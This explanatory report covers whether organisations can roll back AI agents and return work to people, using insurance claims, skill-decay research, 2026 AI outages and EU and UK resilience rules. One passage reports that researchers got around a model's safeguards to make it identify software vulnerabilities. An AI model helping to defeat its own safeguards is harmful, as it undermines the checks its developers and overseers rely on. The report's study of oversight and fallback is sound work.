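# Manual fallback after AI automation, and whether an AI deployment can be rolled back

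## What manual fallback is and why rollback can depend on it

Manual fallback means people doing work without the artificial intelligence (AI) that normally does it, using whatever ordinary software remains. It matters most where an organisation has handed work to AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. In an insurance company, for example, an agent might read a customer's claim, look up the policy, compare the photographs with the repair bill and prepare the payment. If the insurer later finds that the agent is unsafe, it can switch the agent off immediately, but claims will keep arriving. Whether anyone can process them depends on what happened to the staff, their skills and their tools while the agent was doing the work.

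Large companies are adopting agents quickly. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, surveyed 1,719 people for the consultancy McKinsey in May and June 2026. Among respondents at organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% said their employer was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. These are respondents' accounts of their own employers, and an organisation counts even if it is scaling agents in only one function, so the survey is better evidence of how many firms have started scaling agents than of how much work people no longer do.

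*Rollback* means withdrawing an AI system from use and returning the work to an earlier way of doing it. The deployer (the organisation that uses the AI in its own work) usually makes this decision, although the provider (the company that supplies the model) may force it. How hard the decision is depends on fallback capacity and restoration time. *Fallback capacity* is the share of current work that people could do to an acceptable standard without the AI. An organisation can calculate it from its trained staff, their hours and their pace. For example, an insurer's claims department that receives 1,000 claims a week and could settle 300 of them properly by hand has a fallback capacity of 30%. *Restoration time* is the time from switching the AI off until the department handles the required volume to the required standard. Restoration might take a day if the insurer requires only the 300 most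 urgent claims each week, but if it requires all 1,000, restoration includes hiring and training people to settle the other 700.

### From doing the work to leaving it

Insurance claims are a useful example because the work divides into steps. In Computer Weekly's *Insurance industry AI recruitment correlates with success*, Christian Preece of the benchmarking company Evident lists four steps that AI agents can now link together: first notice of loss (the customer's report of the damage), triage (sorting claims by urgency and difficulty), assessment of the evidence, and checks against the policy.

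Before automation, staff do all of this themselves. A handler who processes ordinary claims every day learns what they look like, and so notices an unusual one. AI agents then take over individual steps. For example, the US insurer Travelers has a voice agent that takes customers' first reports of car damage. According to OpenAI, which supplies the model, Travelers expanded the agent from eight states to the whole country within two months.

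Once agents link several steps, staff move from doing the work to checking it. The German insurer Allianz uses seven agents in its Project Nemo system to process claims for spoiled food, which are common after natural catastrophes. The agents handle everything from coverage checks to fraud detection, and a person makes the final decision on payment, according to Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that processing time for claims under 500 Australian dollars fell from about seven days to less than one.

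The person who approves such a payment still exercises judgement, but on a file that software assembled. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how users of agents become approvers, who must judge each step as an expert would while material arrives faster than they can review it. After enough requests for approval, many stop paying close attention, which practitioners call approval fatigue.

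Skills may therefore start to fade while the whole team is still employed. La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, had a language model write 8,356 scenarios of what could go wrong when agents enter particular jobs, and 21.3% of them concerned the erosion of workers' capabilities. In 97% of those, the agent assisted a worker rather than replacing one. That share is high partly because of the categories, since an employer that has replaced a worker no longer has that worker's skills to lose. The scenarios are also hypothetical. Workers who rated a sample from their own occupations found them plausible, at 4.03 out of 5 on average, but those ratings don't measure how often such scenarios occur.

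As the insurer grows more confident in the agents, it stops sending every claim to a person. Allianz reports that 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims were processed fully automatically in 2025. Simple, everyday claims are the easiest to automate, so staff are left with the awkward ones. That may keep experienced handlers sharp on hard cases, but it also takes away the easy cases that newcomers would have learned on.

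Eventually the employer decides it needs fewer people. Allianz Partners, Allianz's assistance and travel insurance subsidiary, plans to cut as many as 1,800 jobs as it adopts AI, according to Claims Journal's *Allianz Unit to Cut as Many as 1,800 Jobs* (2026). Travelers chief executive Alan Schnitzer said that the "claim call center population is down by a third" and that the company would go from four claim call centres to two during the year, Carrier Management (2026) reported.

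These examples come from different insurers and kinds of policy, and none shows one team going through every stage. The stages also overlap. PYMNTS's *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work* reports that Allianz Partners had used agents to cut claims processing from days to minutes while people still made the decisions, so an employer can reduce staff in a unit where people are still doing checks. Automation doesn't always lead to departures either. In the McKinsey survey, 39% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce in the coming year, but the share who had expected this a year earlier was about double the share who then reported a decline.

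### Bainbridge's argument

An insurer that keeps staff to check payments and handle exceptions may be less safe than it feels, even though people are still there to step in. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic reasons in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). The paper was about process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits, where computers ran normal operations and a human operator stood by for trouble.

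Her argument starts with a designer who considers the operator unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator keeps the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which are watching the system and, if it goes wrong, taking over or calling someone more experienced.

Taking over requires skill at controlling the process. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process smoothly to a new level with very few actions, while inexperienced ones made it swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has only been monitoring may perform like a beginner. Diagnosing the fault also becomes harder. People recall knowledge faster when they use it often, and they come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing the result, so Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could fill the gap. The operator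 also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. Manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process, but an operator responding to a sudden alarm has no time to do this.

A person takes over when something is already wrong and unusual actions are needed. They therefore need more skill and a lighter workload than average, but lack of practice has reduced their skill, and their clumsy corrections add to the work.

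Monitoring does little to keep the operator ready to take over. Bainbridge drew on experiments showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can no longer effectively watch a display on which little happens. Keeping a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the owner installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people, the operator also has no way to check those decisions as they happen.

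Reliability therefore makes the problem worse, because a system that hardly ever fails gives its operators almost no practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training. The loss of skill can also stay hidden for years, because the first people to monitor an automated plant once ran it by hand and have skills that later generations will not.

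Bainbridge drew on psychology and a small number of earlier studies to argue that operators lose their skill, but she didn't estimate how quickly. In a 2017 tribute also titled *Ironies of Automation*, Strauch judged that the problems she raised were still unresolved. He cites an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people detected system failures better when they controlled the system by hand than when they monitored an automated one, which supports part of her argument.

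Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents, claiming that overseeing an agent weakens the abilities that oversight requires. Their position paper draws much of its evidence from software developers' accounts of their own work and from studies of other kinds of AI. They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise in the middle of a long plan. This is a good reason to think that agents are harder to check than search results, but an insurer can't use it to estimate how much skill its claims handlers will lose.

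Insurance claims also differ from a chemical plant or an aircraft. Bainbridge distinguished processes that people can shut down cheaply from those they must keep stable, such as an aircraft in the air, and failures that unfold in seconds from slower ones. A claims handler has time to read the file, so losing split-second skill matters less. Volume matters far more, because a claims department must take over every open file at once. Travelers handled more than 1.5 million claims in a year, according to OpenAI, and a catastrophe can generate more than 100,000 within days. Insurers use agents partly to absorb those surges, so withdrawing the agents during one would leave people with a load that they struggled to carry even before automation.

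### What has to survive

Bainbridge's operators were still working at the plant. An organisation that has moved its staff elsewhere can lose individual workers' skills, its knowledge of how the process runs, and the workers themselves, as well as practice.

*Skill decay* is the loss of an ability through lack of practice. *Deskilling* is skill decay in workers whose task a machine has taken over, and *never-skilling* is when newcomers don't learn a task because it was automated before they arrived. One accounting firm discovered how much its staff had forgotten only when it removed its software. The organisation also holds some knowledge of the process, such as which documents a garage's invoice needs, which cases the written rules do not cover, and whom to ring about a disputed valuation. Some of this knowledge was never written down, and written procedures go out of date once nobody follows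 them. Staff numbers also fall through redundancies and when the employer does not replace people who leave.

An organisation can lose any one of these and keep the others. A team may still have all its members but be badly out of practice, or have excellent handlers but only a third of the number it needs. In *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, published in Communications of the ACM, Janet Rafner, a management researcher at Aarhus University, makes a similar distinction between individual expertise and organisational capacity, and warns that unchecked deskilling can erode both.

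The losses also reinforce one another. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, written for Australia's Gradient Institute, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn that an organisation may lose all capacity to perform a task and come to depend fully on the AI. If a task takes years to master and agents do all the junior work, people may lose their usual way of becoming experts. The paper presents this as a risk to plan for and reports no case of it happening.

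The fourth condition is access to the systems, data and permissions that the work requires. Even a skilled, well-staffed team cannot work without it. A claims handler needs a login, a readable record of the policy and the damage, and authority to release a payment. AI agents may exchange data directly between programs, so an insurer that relies on them has little reason to maintain screens for people or renew licences for the old claims software. Bainbridge warned of a similar problem, writing that operators who are highly practised with computer displays may be in serious difficulty if those displays disappear in an emergency. She endorsed a proposal to wire the most important readings directly to the control panel.

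### What rollback can mean

Engineers and managers use the word "rollback" for three different operations. One is replacing the current model or its instructions with an earlier version, such as last month's. This works if the earlier version was sound, and the claims staff don't have to do anything, because an AI still does the work.

Another is undoing an agent's actions, such as recovering a payment made in error or reopening a claim that the agent wrongly refused. Reid and colleagues mention mechanisms for reversing harmful actions among the infrastructure that could make agents safer. A person who can judge claims still has to identify which refusals were wrong, and reversing them doesn't settle who will handle new claims.

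The remaining operation is returning the work to people. An insurer needs to do this when no available version of the AI is trustworthy, or when investigators cannot yet tell whether one is. Rollback in these cases depends on manual fallback, and the rest of this report covers only this kind of rollback.

Rules on AI mostly address the formal power to intervene. Mitchell and colleagues note that the EU AI Act calls for human overseers who can intervene in a system, override it and reverse its output, but that governance frameworks barely address whether overseers can realistically do this. A claims director may have full authority to stop the agents and still hesitate, because customers would go unpaid for longer than they, the regulator or the company could bear. Once restoration takes longer than an organisation can tolerate an interruption, leaving a doubtful system running can look like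 the lesser harm. The question is when an organisation with the formal power to switch off its AI loses the practical ability to do so, and whether it could notice in time.

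## Deciding what the fallback must be able to do

An organisation can't tell whether it has lost the ability to work without its AI until it has decided how much of that ability it needs. A claims director's belief that the team "could manage by hand" is too vague to test. A written requirement states which work must continue, what share of the usual volume the fallback must handle, how many errors are acceptable, how soon the fallback must start and how long it must last.

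The insurer that receives 1,000 claims a week might require its staff to settle the 300 most urgent claims each week with the AI agents off, make no more than two wrong decisions per 100 claims, start within one working day and continue for four weeks. These numbers are invented, but a manager could check each one against a rota, a sample of files or a clock.

### Writing the requirement

The first decision is which work the fallback must cover. Todd Thiemann, an analyst at the research company Omdia, uses the term "minimum viable company" for the assets and services that must be restored before operations can continue, according to ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?* For an insurer, these probably include finding a hotel for a family whose house has burnt down, but not explaining a renewal discount.

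The number of claims staff can handle depends on that choice, because 300 claims for house fires take far more work than 300 for spoiled food. If AI agents have been settling the simple claims, the urgent ones are also likely to be harder than average. The insurer should therefore calculate how many urgent claims its staff can settle in a week.

The error rate allowed in the fallback should depend on how much harm an error does. Wrongly denying a claim may leave a family unable to repair its home, whereas an overpayment costs the insurer money, so it makes sense to set separate limits for the two. The AI's own error rate is a poor standard, since people may never have matched it, or the AI may have made more errors than anyone noticed.

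IT departments already set a *recovery time objective*, the target time for restoring a service. The fallback requirement needs the same kind of target, and the organisation meets it if it restores the service in less time. IT departments also set a *recovery point objective*, the amount of data loss the organisation can tolerate. This limit matters for manual fallback because handlers need to know which claims the agents had already paid.

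How long the fallback lasts determines which temporary measures will work. Staff can work overtime for two days but not for six months. The backlog also grows. If staff settle only 300 of the 1,000 claims that arrive each week, another 700 join the queue each week, and after 18 days about 1,800 customers are waiting.

### A few hours

On Thursday 3 September 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok failed at overlapping times. Outages of one service are common, but Walker noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* (2026) that it is unusual for all three to go down at once.

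Grok failed first, at about 9:30 a.m. US Eastern time, according to ChannelNews' *AI Outage*. ChatGPT followed at 10:58, and Claude's errors began around the same time, according to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports As ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini Crashed*. Schoon (2026) reported in *It's not just you; ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down* that services showed signs of recovery by 11:49.

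Estimates of how long the outage lasted differ, partly because a provider's fix, falling error rates and full recovery are different events. OpenAI said it fixed its routing error within about an hour, ITPro puts the disruptions at two to three hours, and IBTimes Australia reports that all three services had fully recovered by 3:38 p.m. Eastern. An organisation should therefore measure an outage from when its own work stopped to when it resumed.

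If 1,000 weekly claims arrive evenly around the clock, a three-hour outage delays about 18 of them. Most can wait until the afternoon, but a customer on the phone can't. An insurer whose voice agent takes first reports of car accidents needs a person to answer within minutes, so that person must already be at work and have a login. The fallback for an outage this short has to handle very little work, but it has to start almost immediately.

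### Days or weeks

Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, failed worldwide on 12 November 2026, along with other Microsoft 365 services that depend on it. The failure lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). Microsoft said on 14 November that it had fully restored its services, the Associated Press reported in *Microsoft says services fully restored after hours-long global outage* (2026).

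During the Microsoft outage, organisations used whatever fallback they had. Some staff in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) used paper records, and hospitals cancelled some operations. Ireland's health service agreed alternative arrangements for prescriptions with medical organisations (Cunningham, *HSE, Cork councils and State services hit by global Microsoft outage*, 2026). A Colorado jail that couldn't process online bond payments asked people to pay in person, and Immigration New Zealand stopped processing visa applications (Bickerton, *Microsoft Outage hits global operations*, 2026).

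The city council in Hamilton, New Zealand, closed its online payments and some online applications but kept taking payments at its counter. It left the online services closed over the weekend, even as Microsoft's were recovering, and reopened them one by one after checks. All were working by the afternoon of Monday 16 November. A one-day outage thus closed them for about three days. This account comes from an opinion column, Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?*

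The same column gives a reason for caution, particularly with AI agents. Suppose a hospital's purchasing agent sends an order just before the connection drops, and the supplier accepts it, but the confirmation never arrives. When the connection returns, the agent's record still shows the order as unfinished, so it may order again. Someone has to compare the agent's records with the supplier's before the agent resumes. The requirement should state who decides that the AI may resume and what they must check, and the time allowed for the fallback should include those checks.

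Governments can also make an AI system unavailable. On Friday 12 June 2026 the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company received the order at 5:21 p.m. *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer, including Americans the order did not cover.

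The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the suspension after 18 days, Axios reported in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

This was a mild test for most customers. Anthropic had released Fable 5 only three days before the order, so few organisations can have reorganised their work around it, and Anthropic's other models kept running. The same 18 days would have been much harder for an organisation that had used Fable 5 for a year and cut staff.

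The restored model was also somewhat different. Anthropic had added a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said it would flag harmless coding work more often. Fable 5 now passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The benchmark group BridgeMind reran its coding tests and reported that the debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9, according to IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'*. Nobody has independently verified that result, but it is a reason to keep the fallback running until the organisation has tested the restored AI on its own work.

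### No date for return

On the evening of 12 June, customers didn't know when Fable 5 would return. An organisation that withdraws an AI because it is unsafe also doesn't know when the AI will return, possibly for months. The Fable order is only a partial example, because Anthropic disputed that the model was unsafe and soon restored it.

If the AI has no return date, the organisation can't just let work wait. At 300 claims a week, the insurer's queue would reach 9,100 after 13 weeks. Borrowed staff have to go back to their own jobs, and some of the most experienced handlers may be busy rechecking the AI's past decisions. The requirement therefore has to rise over time. The table shows what the insurer might require for each length of absence, again with invented numbers.

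| Absence | Work that must continue | Share of usual volume | Highest error rate | Start within | Keep going for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few hours | Emergency reports by phone | 5% | 5%, with a check the next day | 5 minutes | One day |
| Days or weeks | Emergency reports and urgent payments | 30% | 2% | One working day | Four weeks |
| No return date | Urgent claims, then all claims | 30%, rising to 100% within three months | 2% | One working day | Indefinitely |

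The insurer can accept more errors in the first few hours because the decisions are provisional, such as paying for one night in a hotel. The last row is by far the most expensive. Even if the insurer reaches 100% after three months, it will only be keeping up with new claims and will need more people to clear the old ones.

### What to fall back on

An organisation can fall back on people, older rule-based software or another AI model, or it can stop the service.

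People can handle unusual cases and can start with a telephone and a notebook, but they are slow, and the number of staff limits how many cases they can handle. People took over successfully in some places during the November outage, but this is weak evidence about taking over from AI agents. Hamilton's counter staff and the Colorado jailers had lost email, and they probably handled payments in person as part of their normal work. A claims team whose AI agents have settled every simple claim for two years would have much less practice.

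Rule-based software follows instructions written in advance, such as paying any claim for spoiled food below a fixed sum if the policy is valid and the customer has made no other claim that year. It gives the same answer to the same input, so the insurer can test it thoroughly before relying on it. But it can't interpret an unusual letter from a garage, and someone has to update the rules whenever the policies change. It may also depend on the service that has failed. People who needed an emailed code to log in couldn't use Worcestershire County Council's online social care portals, so the council asked residents to phone in urgent referrals, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Admits Outage Fix 'Is Not Taking as Expected'* (2026).

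Another AI model can take on the full volume if the organisation has connected it to its systems beforehand. Johnny Yu, an analyst at the research company IDC, recommends that organisations heavily dependent on AI arrange to switch between several models. He also told ITPro that, as far as he knows, login credentials and the state of a conversation can't simply move from one model to another. An agent halfway through a claim would have to start again and might repeat something it had already done.

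Stopping the service needs the least preparation, and it can be the right choice where delay does little harm or someone can move the deadline. Eurasia Review reports that Brazil's National Council of Justice suspended procedural deadlines for 12 and 13 November because lawyers could not reliably receive the emailed codes they needed to file documents. An insurer handling a claim for a burst pipe cannot postpone the damage in this way.

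The fallback can differ for each step of the work. An insurer might have people answer the phone and settle urgent claims, let rule-based software pay small claims, and suspend everything else until the AI is back in service.

### Whether the fallback has to be human

An insurer could reasonably decide that it does not need people who can settle claims by hand. If its model failed, switching to another would keep all 1,000 weekly claims moving, whereas its staff could handle only 300. The difference would be greater after a storm, when claims surge. The insurer can also track how well a second supplier's model works by sending it 5% of claims every day, while claims handlers who never settle claims get worse at it. Keeping a second model ready is probably much cheaper than employing hundreds of people to practise.

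The events of 2026 give this view some support. During the Fable 5 suspension, customers could use Anthropic's other models or a competitor's. On 3 September, Claude's errors affected a particular set of models, and Google never confirmed a full outage of Gemini. When a model was unavailable for a few hours, a second supplier and a few people on the phones would often have been enough.

The argument depends on the two models failing separately. Suppose each supplier is unavailable for 0.5% of the year, or about 44 hours. If their failures are independent, both will be down for 0.5% of 0.5% of the year, or about 13 minutes. But if a tenth of each supplier's downtime comes from something they share, such as a data centre or a network, both will be down for more than four hours. An organisation usually can't see enough of its suppliers' infrastructure to know which figure is closer.

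It is unclear whether the September outages overlapped by coincidence. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports that OpenAI blamed a routing error, xAI blamed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, and the providers identified no common cause. Cursor, a coding tool, was disrupted even though it uses models from more than one provider. The company blamed the simultaneous problems at Grok and Claude.

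The November outage clearly involved a shared dependency. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported problems with the connectors that let their models use Microsoft 365, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft 365 outage continues as company sees limited recovery in services* (2026). An agent that needed a customer's emails could not have read them through either company's connector. People could not have read the emails either, but they could at least have telephoned the customer. The switch that stops an agent can fail in the same way. If the agent, its override and the backup software all depend on one login service, the organisation could lose all three at once.

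Shared faults are a greater problem when a model is withdrawn for safety reasons. The government acted on Fable 5 after Amazon researchers got around its safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found in its own tests that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and argued that Amazon's finding therefore did not justify withdrawing Fable 5. For a customer choosing a substitute, the test results also mean that the reason for withdrawing one model can apply equally to its replacements. Faults outside cybersecurity, such as misjudging insurance claims, may not be shared between models, but the insurer would still have to test a substitute for the same fault before relying on it.

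Earlier versions of the same system are even more likely to share a fault. IBTimes Australia reports that Microsoft's engineers could not end the November outage just by rolling back the code, because the underlying defect had been in the servers for months. An insurer that discovers a flaw in its agent might find the same flaw in every version it has kept.

Testing a substitute takes time and skilled people. If the insurer wants to be 95% confident that a new model makes wrong decisions on fewer than 2% of claims, it would need to check about 150 randomly chosen claims and find no errors. A model that is wrong 2% of the time would make no mistakes in 150 claims only about 5% of the time. At half an hour per claim, the check takes 75 hours, or about a week's work for two experienced handlers. A single mistake would mean checking more claims, and detecting rare but serious errors would take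 a much larger sample.

The insurer can do most of this in advance, and a second model that already handles some live claims will have a track record. But the insurer can't test for a fault that nobody has discovered yet, and it has to repeat the tests whenever the supplier changes the model. Every test also needs someone who can tell whether the model settled a claim correctly. An insurer that relies entirely on a substitute AI therefore doesn't need enough people to settle 1,000 claims a week, but it still needs a smaller number who can check the model's decisions.

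A well-tested second model can replace most manual fallback for a few hours or days. If the insurer withdraws an AI as unsafe, people need to be able to handle at least the urgent claims until they have tested whether a substitute has the same fault.

### What the law requires

Financial firms in the EU have the most detailed duties. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since 17 January 2025, covers banks, insurers and other financial companies that buy digital services. Article 28(8) requires a firm to have an exit strategy for any such service that supports a critical or important function. Roughly, this means a function whose failure would seriously harm the firm's finances, the continuity of its services or its compliance with the law. A hosted AI model that decides insurance claims would probably be covered.

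The firm must be able to leave the supplier without disrupting its business, breaching regulatory requirements or harming the continuity and quality of its service to clients. It must document its exit plans, test them sufficiently and review them periodically. It must also identify alternatives, plan how to move the service to another provider or bring it back in-house, and have contingency measures to keep the business running.

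Article 28 does not require the firm to have people who can do the work, because bringing a service in-house can mean running another AI model on the firm's own computers. Article 30 requires the contract to include a transition period in which the supplier continues the service while the firm moves away. This helps in a commercial dispute, but not when the AI is unsafe and the firm needs to switch it off that evening.

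In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises banks and insurers. Under its supervisory statement SS2/21, in effect since 31 March 2022, a firm should develop, maintain and test a business continuity plan and a documented exit strategy for each material outsourcing arrangement. The strategy must cover both a planned exit and a "stressed" one, such as after the supplier's failure. The firm can take the work back, move it to another supplier or find some other workable arrangement, provided that its important services continue.

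The PRA's separate rules on operational resilience come closer to the written requirement this section describes. For each important business service, a firm must set an *impact tolerance*, which is the most disruption it could tolerate, measured in time and, where relevant, other units. Since 31 March 2025, firms have had to be able to stay within those limits during severe but plausible disruptions. An insurer could use its impact tolerance as the start time in its requirement for manual fallback, although the rules don't specify whether people or machines must provide the service.

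Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can decide not to use a system, override or reverse its output, and halt it safely. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend use.

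These duties do not apply yet, because an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules on high-risk systems (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Many claims agents may fall outside the rules, because the list's entry on insurance covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance.

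None of these laws requires an organisation to prove that people can do the work without the AI. The competence requirement in Article 26 comes closest, but it concerns overseeing the system. Someone can be trained to spot a bad decision and stop the agent without being able to settle 300 claims a week. A firm that names manual work as its exit plan under the Digital Operational Resilience Act would have to test that plan, but it could name a second AI supplier instead.

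## Estimating how quickly individual skills fade

The insurer allows its staff two wrong decisions per 100 claims when they work without the AI agents. A handler who met that standard before the insurer introduced the agents may miss it after a year of approving payments that software has prepared. How much her skill has faded depends on how long she has gone without doing the work, how well she first learned it, and the kind of task. Psychologists have studied these factors since the early twentieth century, usually by teaching people a skill, leaving them without practice and testing them again. Little of this research involves AI, and the AI studies below follow doctors, students and programmers rather than office staff whose work has passed to agents.

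### Time, first learning and the kind of task

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 178 results covering 8,719 people. It expressed each loss as an *effect size*, the average score after the break minus the average score straight after training, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary). An effect size of −1 means the average score has fallen to a level that about 84% of the group beat when training ended.

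The average across all the studies was −0.95. The table shows how it varied with the length of the break, using figures from the 1998 paper as reproduced in Tatel's *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (2023).

| Time without practice | Number of results | Average effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 3 | 0.02 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
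| 15 to 28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| More than 365 days | 3 | −1.27 |

The loss does not grow steadily. People tested after one to three months seem to have lost less than people tested within a week. This would make no sense if the rows followed one group over time, but each row draws on different studies, with different tasks and trainees. Half the results come from the first week, only three from beyond a year, and 88% from laboratories. Arthur and colleagues had hoped to fit a curve, but the data did not meet the assumptions of the statistical methods they needed.

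A manager also can't work out from an effect size alone how many more mistakes to expect. The 1998 paper wrongly concludes that after a year the average person performs at less than 92% of their earlier level. The effect size in its abstract, −1.4, means that the average person scores lower than about 92% of the original group did. The size of the drop in points depends on how widely scores vary. If handlers average 90 points on a test with a standard deviation of 4, a loss of one standard deviation takes the average to 86. With a standard deviation of 10, it takes the average to 80.

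The comparisons between kinds of task are more useful to an insurer. Accuracy fell by 1.00 on average and speed by only 0.32. Performance fell by 1.15 on mental tasks and 0.75 on physical ones. Settling a claim is mental work in which accuracy matters, so it is probably among the skills that fade faster. The categories overlap, though, so the effects can't be added together. Open-ended tasks appeared to fade faster than fixed sequences of steps, contrary to earlier research, possibly because most of the open-ended tasks in the data were also mental ones.

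People also did much worse when the later test conditions differed from those in training (−2.07, against −0.94 under similar conditions). The larger figure comes from only four results, but it is a reason not to assume that a claims handler trained on the old software will do equally well on a new screen.

How well someone first learned a skill is harder to measure. Earlier reviewers thought the most important protection against forgetting was *overlearning*, which means continuing to practise after first getting a task right. In one experiment, soldiers who kept practising stripping and reassembling a machine gun beyond that point forgot less. Arthur and colleagues found only a weak effect, but just 30 of their results reported overlearning, and the amounts varied little. An experienced claims handler has settled thousands of claims, which is far more practice than any of these experiments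 gave, so the average effect sizes may overstate how much skill she would lose.

Tatel later analysed 1,352 results from 457 sources, covering only skills that involve bodily movement, such as inserting a breathing tube. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations for each month of little or no use, and speed by 0.06. The journal version, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), estimates that people lost half the accuracy they had gained in training after about 6.5 months, and half the speed after about 13 months.

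These rates were measured on surgeons and soldiers, and it would be a mistake to apply them to claims handlers, who read garage invoices. Time without practice accounted for only about 14% of the variation between studies of accuracy, and the choice of skills can change the estimate a lot. When Tatel reran the 1998 analysis on movement skills alone, the average loss of accuracy within the first week shrank from 1.01 to 0.13.

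Tatel found that accuracy faded about 0.06 standard deviations a month more slowly among people who had occasional chances to use the skill during the break. This probably does carry over, at least in direction, so a handler who still settles a few claims herself each week should lose less skill than a colleague who only approves the agents' work.

The research closest to office work concerns workplace training. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* combines 111 results and finds an average loss of 0.38, less than half the 1998 figure. For breaks longer than a day, average losses ranged from 0.24 to 0.84, with no clear straight-line relationship to the length of the break. Employees forget some of what they have learned, but these results don't support assuming that they lose a fixed percentage each month.

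### Practitioners who stop practising

Health regulators have to decide when a nurse or surgeon has been away too long to return without a check. Main and Anderson (2023), in *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, reviewed the research and found only twelve suitable studies. Skills for high-risk procedures declined between 6 and 18 months after training, and resuscitation skills between 4 and 12 months. An earlier review for Britain's General Medical Council, which they draw on heavily, found that skills declined fastest at the start.

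Main and Anderson found no agreed length of absence after which a regulator should reassess someone. The only evidence on how many hours of practice people need to stay competent was an unpublished 1994 study behind a rule for nurses in Texas. Most of the research concerned novices or recent graduates learning risky procedures, and they did not know whether it applied to simpler work.

They also cite an older American study of 62 doctors who wanted to return to practice. Only 15 were ready with little or no further education. Another 43 needed a structured programme, and four needed to go back into residency, the supervised training that follows medical school. Older doctors and those who had been away longer did worse. Doctors who enter such a programme may be more out of practice than most, but the study is a reason not to assume that qualified people can return to work without retraining.

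Skills for difficult tasks fade first. *Surgery and technical skill decay* (De Andres Crespo, Lykoudis and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 36 medical students practised keyhole surgery exercises for two days. Students retested after six weeks had lost nothing. Those retested after eleven weeks could still grasp objects and place clips as well as before, but were significantly worse at tying knots. This would suggest that insurance claims handlers can return to spoiled-food claims more easily than to disputed liability claims. Handlers who kept working on the hard cases while AI agents settled the simple ones may therefore have kept the skills most likely to fade.

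In *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, Schildt, Pohjola and colleagues (2026) retested medical students a year after teaching them to stitch under magnification in an eight-hour course. Of the original 30 students, 25 returned, and none of them had done more than an hour of such stitching since. Each placed 12 stitches in a silicone tube 6 millimetres wide, as they had before and after the course.

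The median time rose from 28.5 to 34.1 minutes, and the median number of errors from 42 to 56, but the students were still far better than when they began. Schildt and colleagues estimate that the students kept 76% of the speed they gained from training and 68% of the reduction in errors. These estimates are imprecise because there were so few students. The 95% confidence intervals are 60% to 86% for speed and 25% to 92% for errors.

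After a break of about five minutes, the students did the task again. Their speed returned to its level at the end of the course. They still made a median of five more errors than at the end of the course, although this difference could be due to chance, and their quality scores remained significantly lower. A lack of warm-up may explain some of the apparent loss, since the students had warmed up before the earlier tests but not before the one a year later.

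If claims handlers recover in the same way, a manager who tracks only how many claims they settle could declare the fallback ready too early. This is only a loose comparison, because stitching a tube is a short, repetitive task and the students were beginners.

Experts probably keep their skills better than novices, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Main and Anderson cite a study in which experienced gynaecological surgeons kept their keyhole surgery skills while novices returned to their pre-training level. However, De Andres Crespo and colleagues report that the experts carried on operating every day while the novices did no keyhole surgery at all, so the study compares people who practised with people who didn't.

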